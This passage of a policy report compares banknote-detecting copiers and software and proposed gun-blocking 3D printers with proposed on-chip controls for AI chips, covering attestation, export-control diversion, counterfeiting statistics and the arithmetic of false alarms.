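# What Anti-Counterfeiting Hardware and Copy Protection Teach About On-Chip Controls for AI Compute

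## How devices enforce rules, and what is proposed for AI chips

An embedded restriction is a limit on use that a manufacturer builds into a device's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), and it works without the user's consent. Many colour copiers will not reproduce a banknote, and most game consoles will not start a disc that the console's maker has not approved. Researchers and legislators, mostly in the United States, now want similar restrictions in the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. An on-chip control, or hardware-enabled mechanism, is an embedded restriction or check in an AI chip or its board, meant to enforce a rule or verify compliance with it. Most of these proposals have not been implemented. Owners, hobbyists and criminals have had copiers, printers, disc players and consoles with embedded restrictions for up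 to forty years, so anyone can examine how well those restrictions have worked.

### Four kinds of restriction

Embedded restrictions fall into four kinds, and some devices combine them.

- Refusing a forbidden task: a colour copier detects a banknote on the glass and will not copy it.
- Marking output so that someone can trace it: many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page, which encode the printer's identity.
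- Running only what holds a valid key: a console starts a game only if the game carries the maker's approval in coded form.
- Reporting a device's identity or place: Intel's Pentium III processor of 1999 had a serial number that software could read.

These methods have different weaknesses. A device that refuses jobs must recognize which ones are prohibited, so it can block a legitimate job or miss a prohibited one. Marks prevent nothing and help only investigators who can read them. A key check establishes that someone approved the content, without examining the content itself. A report helps only to the extent that whoever receives it is willing to act.

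### Keys, signatures and attestation

A console that runs only approved games usually recognises them by a digital signature. The maker generates two linked numbers, keeps one private and stores the other, public number in every console. The maker uses the private number to compute a signature for each approved game. The console checks the signature with the public number, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one bit of the game. A chip can check its firmware in the same way, so that it starts only with firmware from its maker.

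All this assumes that nobody can work out the private number from the public one, and that assumption looks less safe than it once did. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. A signature check fixed in a chip's silicon cannot easily be upgraded.

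A device key is a secret number stored in a chip that the chip uses to prove its identity or unlock content. One use is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, so that an outsider can check them. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, joins it to the random number and signs the pair with its device key. The outsider then checks the signature against the maker's records of genuine chips, and the fingerprint against the approved version. Because the random number is new each time, an old answer cannot be reused. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives everyday examples: Google checks the chips in its data centres remotely, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's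 computer to prevent cheating.

Attestation depends on the device key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, other chips can pose as the original and report a false location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security issue in location checks. The remedy after a leak is revocation, which means withdrawing trust from the compromised key or device. Someone must first notice the leak, and then every machine that does the checking must be told. If honest owners hold the same key, their devices stop working too.

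Tamper resistance makes a chip hard to open or alter. Tamper evidence means that an attempt leaves a lasting trace, which is cheaper and may be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. For AI chips, CNAS recommended starting with tamper evidence and working towards full tamper-proofing, and estimated that the technical work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. It wanted the extra work because commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

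A class break is an attack that, once it defeats one device, works immediately on every other device of the same design. If finding a flaw costs an attacker F and applying it costs c per device, defeating N devices costs F + cN. In a class break c is close to zero, so the average cost per device falls almost to zero as N grows. If every chip holds its own key and an attacker must extract each one separately, c stays high and the total cost rises substantially with each chip. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who compares on-chip controls to the copy protection on films and music, argues that a control on AI chips must force attackers to defeat each chip separately if it is to have long-term value.

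### Why AI chips are a point of control

The main inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and sent across a border in seconds, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can possess at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from this difference and adds that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them would therefore not affect the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

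Few firms can make AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, names the Taiwanese company TSMC as the firm that makes the logic wafers and joins logic to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that persuaded these companies to add a control could reach most new AI chips, but not all, because Huawei designs its own in China. As Rohlf warns, a control protects nothing if some sufficiently powerful chips lack it, because buyers will switch to those chips.

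Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, also needs many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year took no more than 10^26 operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order had required developers to report a training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter replied that the statement does not rule out the largest models having used more.

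The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, or 10,000 of them for most of a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that roughly 10,000 H100s is also the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect. It concludes that finding hidden sites is the first part of an international agreement to fail as the computation needed for training falls. Monitoring each chip does not fail in this way, because it does not depend on the size of the building. Smaller training runs therefore strengthen the case for putting the check in the chip, but they also make every chip that escapes the check matter more.

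The more immediate motive is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the restrictions, has struggled with diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country not permitted to have it. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many more pass through server builders, distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods, although they may not ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable under US law, but tracing their sales may require company records and inspections abroad that BIS cannot get without another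 government's help. BIS also has a small budget and old technology. Even on-site inspections can mislead. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro of staging an inspection with dummy machines after the real ones had gone to China.

BIS has responded with wider rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. The same rule covers data centres outside China that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. A location check can't detect this remote use, because a customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia without the chip moving.

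CNAS saw on-chip controls as a way out of this cycle. It argued that broad export bans hurt American sellers and irritate allies, whereas a restriction built into the chip could go wherever the chip goes and target particular users or uses.

### The proposals for AI chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms. The first three verify what a chip has computed, how many chips are connected together, and where a chip is located. The fourth, offline licensing, lets a chip work only while it holds a valid licence. Other proposals would cap a chip's speed or its connections to other chips, require several parties to approve a large training run, or add an off-switch. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and found off-switches in four and licensing through firmware in three. Location verification is the nearest to becoming law, through the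 Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026) reported in November, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that Congress was negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill.

### Questions for every case

Seven questions make the older devices comparable with one another and with AI chips.

1. What exactly does the device recognise or check? No circuit can detect counterfeiting or a dangerous training run as such. It detects a stand-in, such as a printed pattern, a count of operations or the delay on a signal, and the stand-in may fit the rule badly.

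2. Who is the opponent, and what is a defeat worth to them? CNAS separates settings in which users have little reason to cheat from those in which they cheat covertly or openly. Rohlf grants that the security hardware in the iPhone has held up well in recent years, but points out that a state trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

3. Does one defeat serve everyone? This is the matter of class breaks, and it includes people with no skill of their own who can obtain the result from someone else.

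4. Can the maker repair the device in the field? A maker can patch a flaw only if the update arrives and the owner installs it, and an owner who benefits from the flaw will not. CNAS's answer is a security module that stops the chip from operating until it has current firmware. Rohlf doubts that patching will be straightforward even then, with the hardware in an adversary's hands.

5. Who pays, and who benefits? Circuits that enforce a rule take up space on the chip that could have done computing, so the maker and the customer bear a cost for somebody else's policy. Sometimes the maker gains as well. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia might want such controls to keep customers from using cheap gaming chips for AI training against its terms of service, and that chip firms might accept monitoring in return for a larger export market. CNAS would have had the Commerce Department offer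 that bargain explicitly.

6. What does the owner know? CNAS maintains that on-chip controls require neither secret monitoring nor back doors. An owner who knows about a restriction can refuse to buy the product, or complain to a legislator. One who learns of it years later may stop trusting the maker's other products too.

7. How could anyone know whether it worked? Avellar and Grunewald argue, reasonably, that a check can be worth having even if some people evade it, provided that it makes evasion more expensive. Testing that claim takes a count of the evasions, or at least a decent estimate, and for AI chips the starting figures are poor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which researchers could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture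 of smaller firms and unknown owners. When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the diversion allegations, he did not give them a number.

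## Copiers and image software that refuse banknotes

Colour copiers spread through offices in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and workers with no knowledge of printing could make a passable copy of a banknote. European central banks expected people to be able to do the same at home soon afterwards. Manufacturers worried that governments would ban or tightly regulate their machines if counterfeiters started using them. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history drawn mainly from government documents, describes how these fears led central banks and manufacturers to negotiate. Mitchell, in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, adds that the G10 central banks set up a study group on copiers and scanners. The banks dealt with a trade association of business-machine makers, almost all of them Japanese at the time.

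Before copiers could detect banknotes, central banks relied on how the note was printed. Its fine lines turn into coarse, wavy bands when a low-resolution machine copies them, so anyone can see that the copy is false. Murdoch (2006) explains in *Software detection of banknote images* that sharper copiers made this defence ineffective. Manufacturers responded with colour copiers that search each page for a particular pattern and stop if they find it. Later, makers of image-editing software, home scanners and inkjet printers added a different check.

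### The circles and the watermark

The public learned about the copiers' pattern from an outsider, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge. In early 2002 he was experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that refused to copy banknotes, and found the cause on the new 10-euro note. His single-page *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes five circles, each a millimetre across, usually yellow but green or orange on some notes. The copier detects small circles of this kind, then checks whether five of them are in the right arrangement. The name combines the constellation Orion with EUR, the currency code for the euro.

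Designers repeat the group of circles across the note at different angles and often disguise it. The circles were the heads of musical notes on an earlier £20 note showing the composer Edward Elgar, and they are the zeros in tiny yellow numbers on some US bills. The pattern has appeared since about 1996. A 1994 patent application suggests that the Japanese electronics firm Omron devised it, but central banks have said almost nothing about it. China, India and several other countries print a different arrangement of five circles.

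A copier with this check refuses to copy any document that has the circles, so some cheques and property deeds carry the pattern too. In December 2025, victims of a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, an American health insurer, received settlement cheques with several copies of the pattern printed on them.

The second mark belongs to the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), the central banks' software component that detects protected banknotes in digital images. According to Mitchell, its core is a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc. A digital watermark is an alteration spread through a picture, too slight for people to notice but regular enough for software to detect. Central banks build it into the note's artwork. An internal email at the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing (Cameron 2004, in *Adobe & the BEP*) also calls the technology "the digital watermark". Tests by Murdoch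 and others showed that the software does not depend on Kuhn's circles. When the software detects a protected note, it stops the job and displays a message that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs. The message also refers the user to a central-bank website on the rules for reproducing money.

Both checks have an unusual advantage because the people who want the restriction also design what the machine must recognise. A central bank can print a machine-readable mark on every new note. Nobody can put such a mark on the parts of a home-made gun, which some legislators want 3D printers to refuse to print, or on a forbidden AI training run, because the user writes the program.

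Protection arrived slowly because it requires both a marked note and a machine that checks for the mark. The US $20 note gained the circles with the 2004 series, and the $100 note only with the 2009 series. Older notes remained valid, and owners kept their older copiers. An on-chip control that needs new circuitry would likewise be missing from the 20 million or so frontier AI chips that already exist.

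### A free component from the central banks

The governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system against computer-based counterfeiting in May 2000. Digimarc was already involved. Its November 1999 filings for a stock-market listing include a development and licence agreement for a "Counterfeit Deterrence System". The Bank for International Settlements announced the system publicly on 9 March 2004 in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The Bank named the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) as the developer and said that several leading hardware and software makers had adopted the system voluntarily. Adobe had included it in its image editor, Photoshop, about five months earlier.

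The CBCDG grew out of the study group of the 1990s. In 2004 it had 27 members and met once a year at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, where it also had its secretariat. It now lists 36 members, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the central banks or note-printing authorities of 35 countries. Japan, South Africa, Turkey and the United States are members, but China and India are not.

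Central banks pay for the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) software, which manufacturers receive for free, according to a Federal Reserve spokeswoman quoted in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*. The article also reports that the Fed allocated $2.9 million to research on counterfeiting deterrence in fiscal 2003, but that sum covered its research in general and is not the price of the CDS. Digimarc counts the central banks as customers, and Digimarc (2022) announced that they had renewed their contract with the company two years early, extending it to 31 December 2029.

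Manufacturers receive a sealed component that they can build into a product, but the central banks do not show them how it recognises a note. Murdoch, in *Software Detection of Currency*, points out that even developers whose programs contain the code do not know the details of its method. This secrecy makes counterfeiters' work harder, but it also leaves the seller unable to explain or fully inspect part of its own product.

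### Why makers agreed, and the European mandate

The official explanation, from the Bank for International Settlements, was that makers had joined because they recognised the harm that counterfeit money does to their customers and the public. Kevin Connor, an Adobe product manager, made the same point in a draft statement that appears in *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004), an email from a Federal Reserve official. He compared a counterfeit note to a hot potato, because whoever holds it last takes the loss. No government reimburses people who accept fake money in good faith, he wrote, and the person left with the note might be an Adobe customer. Connor also wrote that Adobe had tried to "largely satisfy government requests" without affecting normal use.

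Banknote detection placed little burden on makers. The code was free, Adobe reported a delay of a fraction of a second, and most customers would never scan a banknote. A location check or licence for AI chips, by contrast, would affect every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

Firms also had reason to expect a law if they refused. *Tracking dots in printers* argues that copier makers accepted a separate tracing scheme in the 1990s to avoid being compelled. It infers this motive from the documents and the makers' position. The same motive is at least as plausible for the CDS, because the threat of a law was explicit by 2004. In January of that year, CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press report, mentioned a formal European proposal to require anti-counterfeiting technology from all software companies.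 Pinsent Masons' *Don't bother trying to scan and print your banknotes* relayed a newspaper report that the European Union was drafting legislation for products such as scanners and printers and would publish it within the year.

The ECB openly favoured EU rules that would oblige manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to build in the anti-counterfeiting system, as The Irish Times reported in *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The ECB's August bulletin, quoted in Business Recorder (2004), explained that Europe had traditionally used technical obstacles to deter counterfeiters rather than relying heavily on law enforcement. A mandate on equipment makers would have extended this approach from banknotes to the equipment used to copy them.

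The mandate does not seem to have followed. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written when the group had 32 members, still calls adoption voluntary but adds that several countries were considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions. The ECB's *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2025), on a programme to protect the euro, reports that the CBCDG supports and uses counterfeit deterrence systems but mentions no legal duty on manufacturers.

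### The Photoshop dispute

Adobe released Photoshop CS in October 2003 without telling buyers that it contained the CDS. The central banks had asked the company not to publicise it. A customer then found that the program behaved strangely with an image of a $20 note and complained in Adobe's online forum.

On 7 January 2004 Connor sent the draft statement to Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada, with the subject line "Cat's out of the bag", and remarked that the outcry had taken a little longer than expected. Wall forwarded it to Eugenie Foster at the Federal Reserve. The next day Foster told other US officials that events were going much as the central banks had expected, and that Adobe's text needed only a few minor edits. The exchange is public because the US government later released it to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had requested the records.

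Adobe confirmed the story on 9 January. Digimarc confirmed that it had produced the code under contract to the banks but would not discuss details, according to MacTech's *Photoshop CS uses anti counterfeiting technology* (2004). Connor told the Associated Press that the average customer would never encounter the check, and that it "just didn't seem like something meaningful to communicate". But many customers complained about censorship on Adobe's message boards, and some predicted that the company would block copyrighted or sexual images next. By Adobe's own account, that has not happened. Its current notice to customers, *Photoshop and CDS*, discloses a check for detailed images of banknotes and mentions no other kind of picture.

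People with a lawful reason to use pictures of money had a stronger complaint. In *Adobe clarifies counterfeit deterrence stance*, Alberts (2004) reports that Adobe admitted its software blocked scans of banknotes even when the intended use was legal. The company referred users to their central banks, which were supposed to supply images that Photoshop would open. Jason Sheldon, a British designer, already had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes. According to The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004), Adobe advised him to ask the Bank for special notes that the software would accept, but the Bank had never heard of them. eWEEK, whose art department often used pictures of money within the rules, argued in *Software Users Shouldn't be Treated Like Criminals* that an on-screen warning would have been enough.

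In March the Bank for International Settlements promised that central banks would make banknote images available wherever the system restricted copying. By then, products with the restriction had been on sale for months, and the authorities had not publicly explained how lawful users could get the images they needed. The mistake was avoidable, because anyone could foresee that advertisers and magazines would want pictures of money, even without knowing how the detector works.

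On 14 January, five days after Adobe's confirmation, Wired reported that the check was easy to defeat. Adobe still kept it in Photoshop, and the CBCDG continued to add members.

The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the technology. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have told its customers about it prominently, and wondered how closely the central banks had let the company study the code. Since the software was not Adobe's own, he said, a suspicious person might ask "what else is it doing?"

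The central banks answered that the CDS does nothing else. The Bank for International Settlements stated in March 2004 that the technology cannot track the use of a computer or imaging device. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that independent testing confirmed that the CDS does not affect privacy in any way, but it neither names the tester nor describes the tests. The claim is believable, because software that stops a job on the spot does not need to report anything. Customers still had to take it on trust, and they had some reason for caution because many of the same central banks had been party to the secret scheme under which colour printers marked their pages for tracing.

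### Whom the check stops

Detection in copiers and image software works against a limited group of counterfeiters. In *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), written for the US Treasury bureau that prints banknotes, the National Research Council judged the most significant threat to US currency to be opportunists, people who work alone with little or no traditional counterfeiting skill. Built-in detection can reach them because they use ordinary home or office equipment. Petty criminals add special materials and processes, professionals use printing technology, and state-sponsored counterfeiters have advanced equipment that requires large amounts of capital. The Council recommended different defences for each group. For professionals, it recommended features that require substantial investment to reproduce.

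A counterfeiter with a printing press never encounters the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). In 2004, The Register described Adobe's banknote-detection feature as no defence against professionals with plates and special paper. The likely opponents of an on-chip control are smuggling networks and companies or governments that want thousands of AI chips. They have far more in common with professional and state-sponsored counterfeiters than with someone who puts a £20 note on an office scanner.

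A check that people can defeat is still worth keeping, partly because defeating it does not complete the crime. The counterfeiter must still print each note, make it feel right and pass it to someone who may look at it closely. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* gives the maximum sentence in the United Kingdom as ten years in prison. In the cost formula for a class break, a published defeat may bring the cost of getting past the software close to zero, but the cost and risk of making and passing every note remain. The CBCDG presents the CDS as one layer of protection among several. By contrast, a stolen copy of a film is as good as the original, and anyone can duplicate it for nothing.

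The warning about the law may well also deter someone who scans a banknote on a whim, even if it would not stop a determined person. This seems likely, but it is a guess, and the central banks' public statements do not give figures to support it.

Another weakness is that amateurs can buy professionally made counterfeits instead of copying notes themselves. The ECB's 2025 opinion cites the European Commission's concern that high-quality counterfeit euros and security features are increasingly available online. The Bank of England cautions that many of these offers are scams, so the trade is probably smaller than the advertisements suggest.

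### What the counterfeiting figures can show

The best-known American figures seem to count against detection. In Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006), an official of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, said that digitally made notes had risen in ten years from less than 1 per cent of the counterfeits the agency caught to over 50 per cent. Another official figure puts the share at about 52 per cent in 2005, when the agency made 584 seizures of computers and other digital equipment. The Journal of Accountancy's *Technology Boosts Counterfeit Circulation* (2007) puts it at 54 per cent of the $62 million seized in fiscal 2006. The National Research Council attributed the trend to rapid improvements in cameras, scanners and printers, which were giving opportunists and petty criminals near-professional ability.

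The rise in these figures does not show that detection failed. For most of that decade, the US notes in circulation did not carry the circles, and Photoshop did not have the CDS until late 2003. The figures are also shares, which can rise because other methods decline. The shift was mainly American. Route Fifty reports that traditional methods remained much more common overseas, largely because they make better forgeries. No one knows how much steeper the rise would have been without the checks.

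More recent counts are low, but it would be equally wrong to credit detection for that. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn that year, or 14 per million genuine notes. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives 554,000 and 18 per million for 2024. The ECB removed about 307,000 in the first half of 2004, when some 9 billion euro notes were in circulation, an annual rate of roughly 68 per million. The rate has therefore fallen by about four-fifths. Euro notes have carried the circles since their launch in 2002, so the introduction of the circles cannot explain this later fall, though the gradual replacement of old copiers and software might explain some of it. The ECB also says that most of the counterfeits it finds have no security features or very poor imitations of them, so crude forgery has evidently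 continued through two decades of detection.

The British figures are more informative because they rise as well as fall. According to the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics*, 747,000 counterfeits turned up in 2012, 251,000 in 2015, 481,000 in 2018 and 99,000 in 2024. The number doubled to 200,000 in 2025, but that was only about 41 per million genuine notes. Most of these were £20 notes, which have carried the circles since 1999. Because the circles were present throughout, they cannot explain why the count fell by two-thirds in three years and then almost doubled in the next three. Police work can have a large effect. In 2019, bulk seizures took 536,000 counterfeits before they entered circulation, more than the 455,000 found in use that year.

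The Bank of England attributes the fall since 2019 to sturdier polymer notes, the withdrawal of the old paper designs, police action against producers and distributors, and the move to electronic payments. It does not mention detection in copiers or software. Older American evidence also shows how much the note itself matters. Around 2000, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a considerably lower proportion of counterfeits among notes of the new 1990s design than among older ones, even though the new design did not yet have the circles.

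Seizure figures are even harder to interpret, because a drop could mean that criminals made less counterfeit money or that investigators found less of it. Mihalek (2024) reports in *How the crime of counterfeiting is making a comeback* that the Secret Service seized nearly $22 million in counterfeit cash in 2023, about a third of the total for fiscal 2006.

To isolate the effect of detection, a researcher would need to compare notes with and without the mark that are otherwise identical, or machines that differ only in whether they check for it. Central banks usually introduce machine-readable marks in redesigns that also add other security features, which confounds the first comparison. The second requires a list of the products that contain the CDS, and in 2004 the Federal Reserve would not even say how many companies used it, citing confidentiality agreements. A count of refused copies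 would be the most direct evidence, but the software cannot track its users and does not report refusals to the central banks.

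## Proposals to make 3D printers refuse gun parts

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. People use 3D printers to make toys, repair parts and prosthetic limbs, and some have used them to make guns. In 2026, legislators in New York, Washington State and California proposed requiring new printers sold in their states to check each design and refuse any that would produce gun parts. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, notes that people in these debates often cite the banknote check as a model. But the states have no detector to give manufacturers, whereas the central banks supplied a finished one and asked manufacturers to use it.

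### What the states proposed

New York acted first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026). The main provision, published as the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines "blocking technology" as anything that stops a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked and cleared the file. The forbidden objects are firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers (the body of a gun), and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut shapes out of solid material.

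None of this binds printer makers yet. The law took effect in mid-June, and the state then had 90 days to convene a group of experts. The group has a year to recommend standards, officials then have nine months to turn them into rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban begins around June 2029. If the experts find that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state need not write any rules until they find that it is.

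A companion provision, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), sets out the penalties. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and make the seller return the money, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A fixed penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to members of the gun industry, as state law defines them. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences may buy an unrestricted printer once the attorney general approves the purchase.

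An earlier New York bill would have required a check on the buyer. The state would have had 15 business days to tell a seller whether a customer was eligible to buy a printer, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The bill went to a committee in January 2026.

Washington's proposal was harsher and would have taken effect sooner. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have banned sales of printers without blocking features after 1 July 2027. Manufacturers would have had to attest, under penalty of perjury, that their printers complied. A company that broke the rule would have committed a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $15,000. The bill did not require detection to have a "perfect success rate", but it did require features that even a user with significant technical skill could not defeat. It died in committee on 12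 March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). The legislature did pass a separate bill that restricts unlicensed gun-making and the distribution of design files without requiring changes to printers, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

California lawmakers replaced a strict bill with a conditional one. The June version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), would have required the state's Department of Justice to set performance standards and publish a list of compliant printers. It would also have set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a misdemeanour to disable the check in order to make guns. The Assembly gave final approval to a much weaker text on 31 August, by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

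The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), became law on 26 September and leaves the technical question to ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027 the Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The law drops the misdemeanour and the $25,000 penalty and sets no penalty of its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt, although the text contains no express exception for reselling one.

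Stevenson, in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, thinks ASTM is unlikely to write such a standard, and that without one the law would be "effectively neutered". As of December 2026, two states have laws, but neither yet requires manufacturers to install anything.

### A printed mark and a mechanical shape

A copier only has to find the mark on a banknote, but a gun part has no such mark. To make one, someone draws the part as a three-dimensional model. A program called a slicer divides the model into layers and converts them into a list of movement commands, known as G-code. The printer carries out these commands one by one, such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) describes a simple rectangular part whose G-code is 173,490 lines long. G-code doesn't have to identify the object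 or its purpose.

To recognise a gun part, software must work from the 3D model or reconstruct the shape from the printer's commands. It can then compare the shape with a library of known gun designs, or try to infer what the part would do. New York's law lets the state build such a library, including scans of seized guns, and share it with manufacturers. A library covers only what officials have already collected, so they must keep adding to it. The software also needs a threshold for how closely a shape must match before the printer refuses it. A looser threshold catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless parts, such as hinges and brackets.

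Judging what a part does is harder still. Weinberg points out that even expensive engineering software cannot determine whether a spring is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult, and that a gun's safety switch looks much like a switch on a door. EFF made a similar point about the New York proposal, writing that guns "aren’t a highly specific design like paper currency".

The Washington bill listed three places to put the check. The first was the printer's firmware. EFF argues that many printers have too little computing power for this and would have to send every design to a remote server. The second was a single slicer, with the printer refusing commands from any other program. The third was a "handshake", in which the printer would accept work from several approved slicers if each proved its identity, for example with a digital watermark. The handshake brings back a mark that a machine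 can recognise, but the mark shows only that an approved program has checked the file, and that program must still distinguish gun parts from ordinary parts such as hinges.

### Why most alarms would be false

A false positive is a harmless job that the detector flags, and a false negative is a forbidden job that it lets through. People often describe a detector by a single figure, such as "99 per cent accurate", which doesn't show how the rarity of forbidden jobs affects its results.

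Suppose owners send one million jobs to their printers, and 100 of these are gun parts. Suppose the detector catches 99 per cent of gun parts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. These numbers are invented and favor the detector.

- Of the 100 gun parts, the detector flags 99 and misses one.
- Of the 999,900 harmless jobs, it flags 9,999.
- It therefore raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are correct.

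Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, if a fraction *p* of jobs is forbidden, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Raising *s* to 100 per cent barely helps, because it adds only one correct alarm and leaves nearly 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 10,100.

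Copies of banknotes are presumably rare among office copies too. The banknote check works despite this because its designers chose a pattern that seldom appears by accident, which keeps *f* very small, whereas the designer of a gun detector cannot choose what guns look like.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If the printer refuses the job, thousands of people cannot make a legal object and may have nobody to appeal to. If a person reviews the alarms, most of the designs they look at will belong to innocent customers. California's June bill at least required standards for acceptable rates of both false alarms and missed gun parts. The enacted laws require minimum performance standards but do not specify a rate for either error.

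### The sponsors' case

Home-made guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, are hard for police to trace, and their makers avoid the background check that a licensed dealer must run. In 2023 police submitted nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities, compared with about 1,600 six years earlier, according to a US Department of Justice report cited in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The report did not specify how many came from 3D printers, and many ghost guns come from kits.

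Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill, found in data from twenty cities that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, but the size of the problem is hard to judge without the starting count. The group also reports that police in San Jose arrested a teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and that investigators in Santa Clara County found a printer still running in a closet beside 35 machine-gun conversion devices. One of the bill's prominent examples, in which police in Santa Rosa seized 167 guns and three printers, is weaker evidence because 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that factories had made most of them.

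Everytown argues that existing laws punish people after they have made a gun, whereas a check in the printer could stop them from making it. Its best examples are teenagers using ordinary home printers. They resemble the opportunists that banknote detection was meant to stop, and a default setting might well deter some of them even if it didn't stop a determined gunsmith. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, went further in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), saying the law could be "a complete game changer".

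Everytown also told the California committee that the necessary technology already exists. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* disputes this. Several bills cite a small Spanish company's product as the answer, but the article found only a 2024 press release for it. The New York and California laws also suggest that legislators were not sure a working detector existed, because they include clauses for what happens if it does not.

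### Objections and replies

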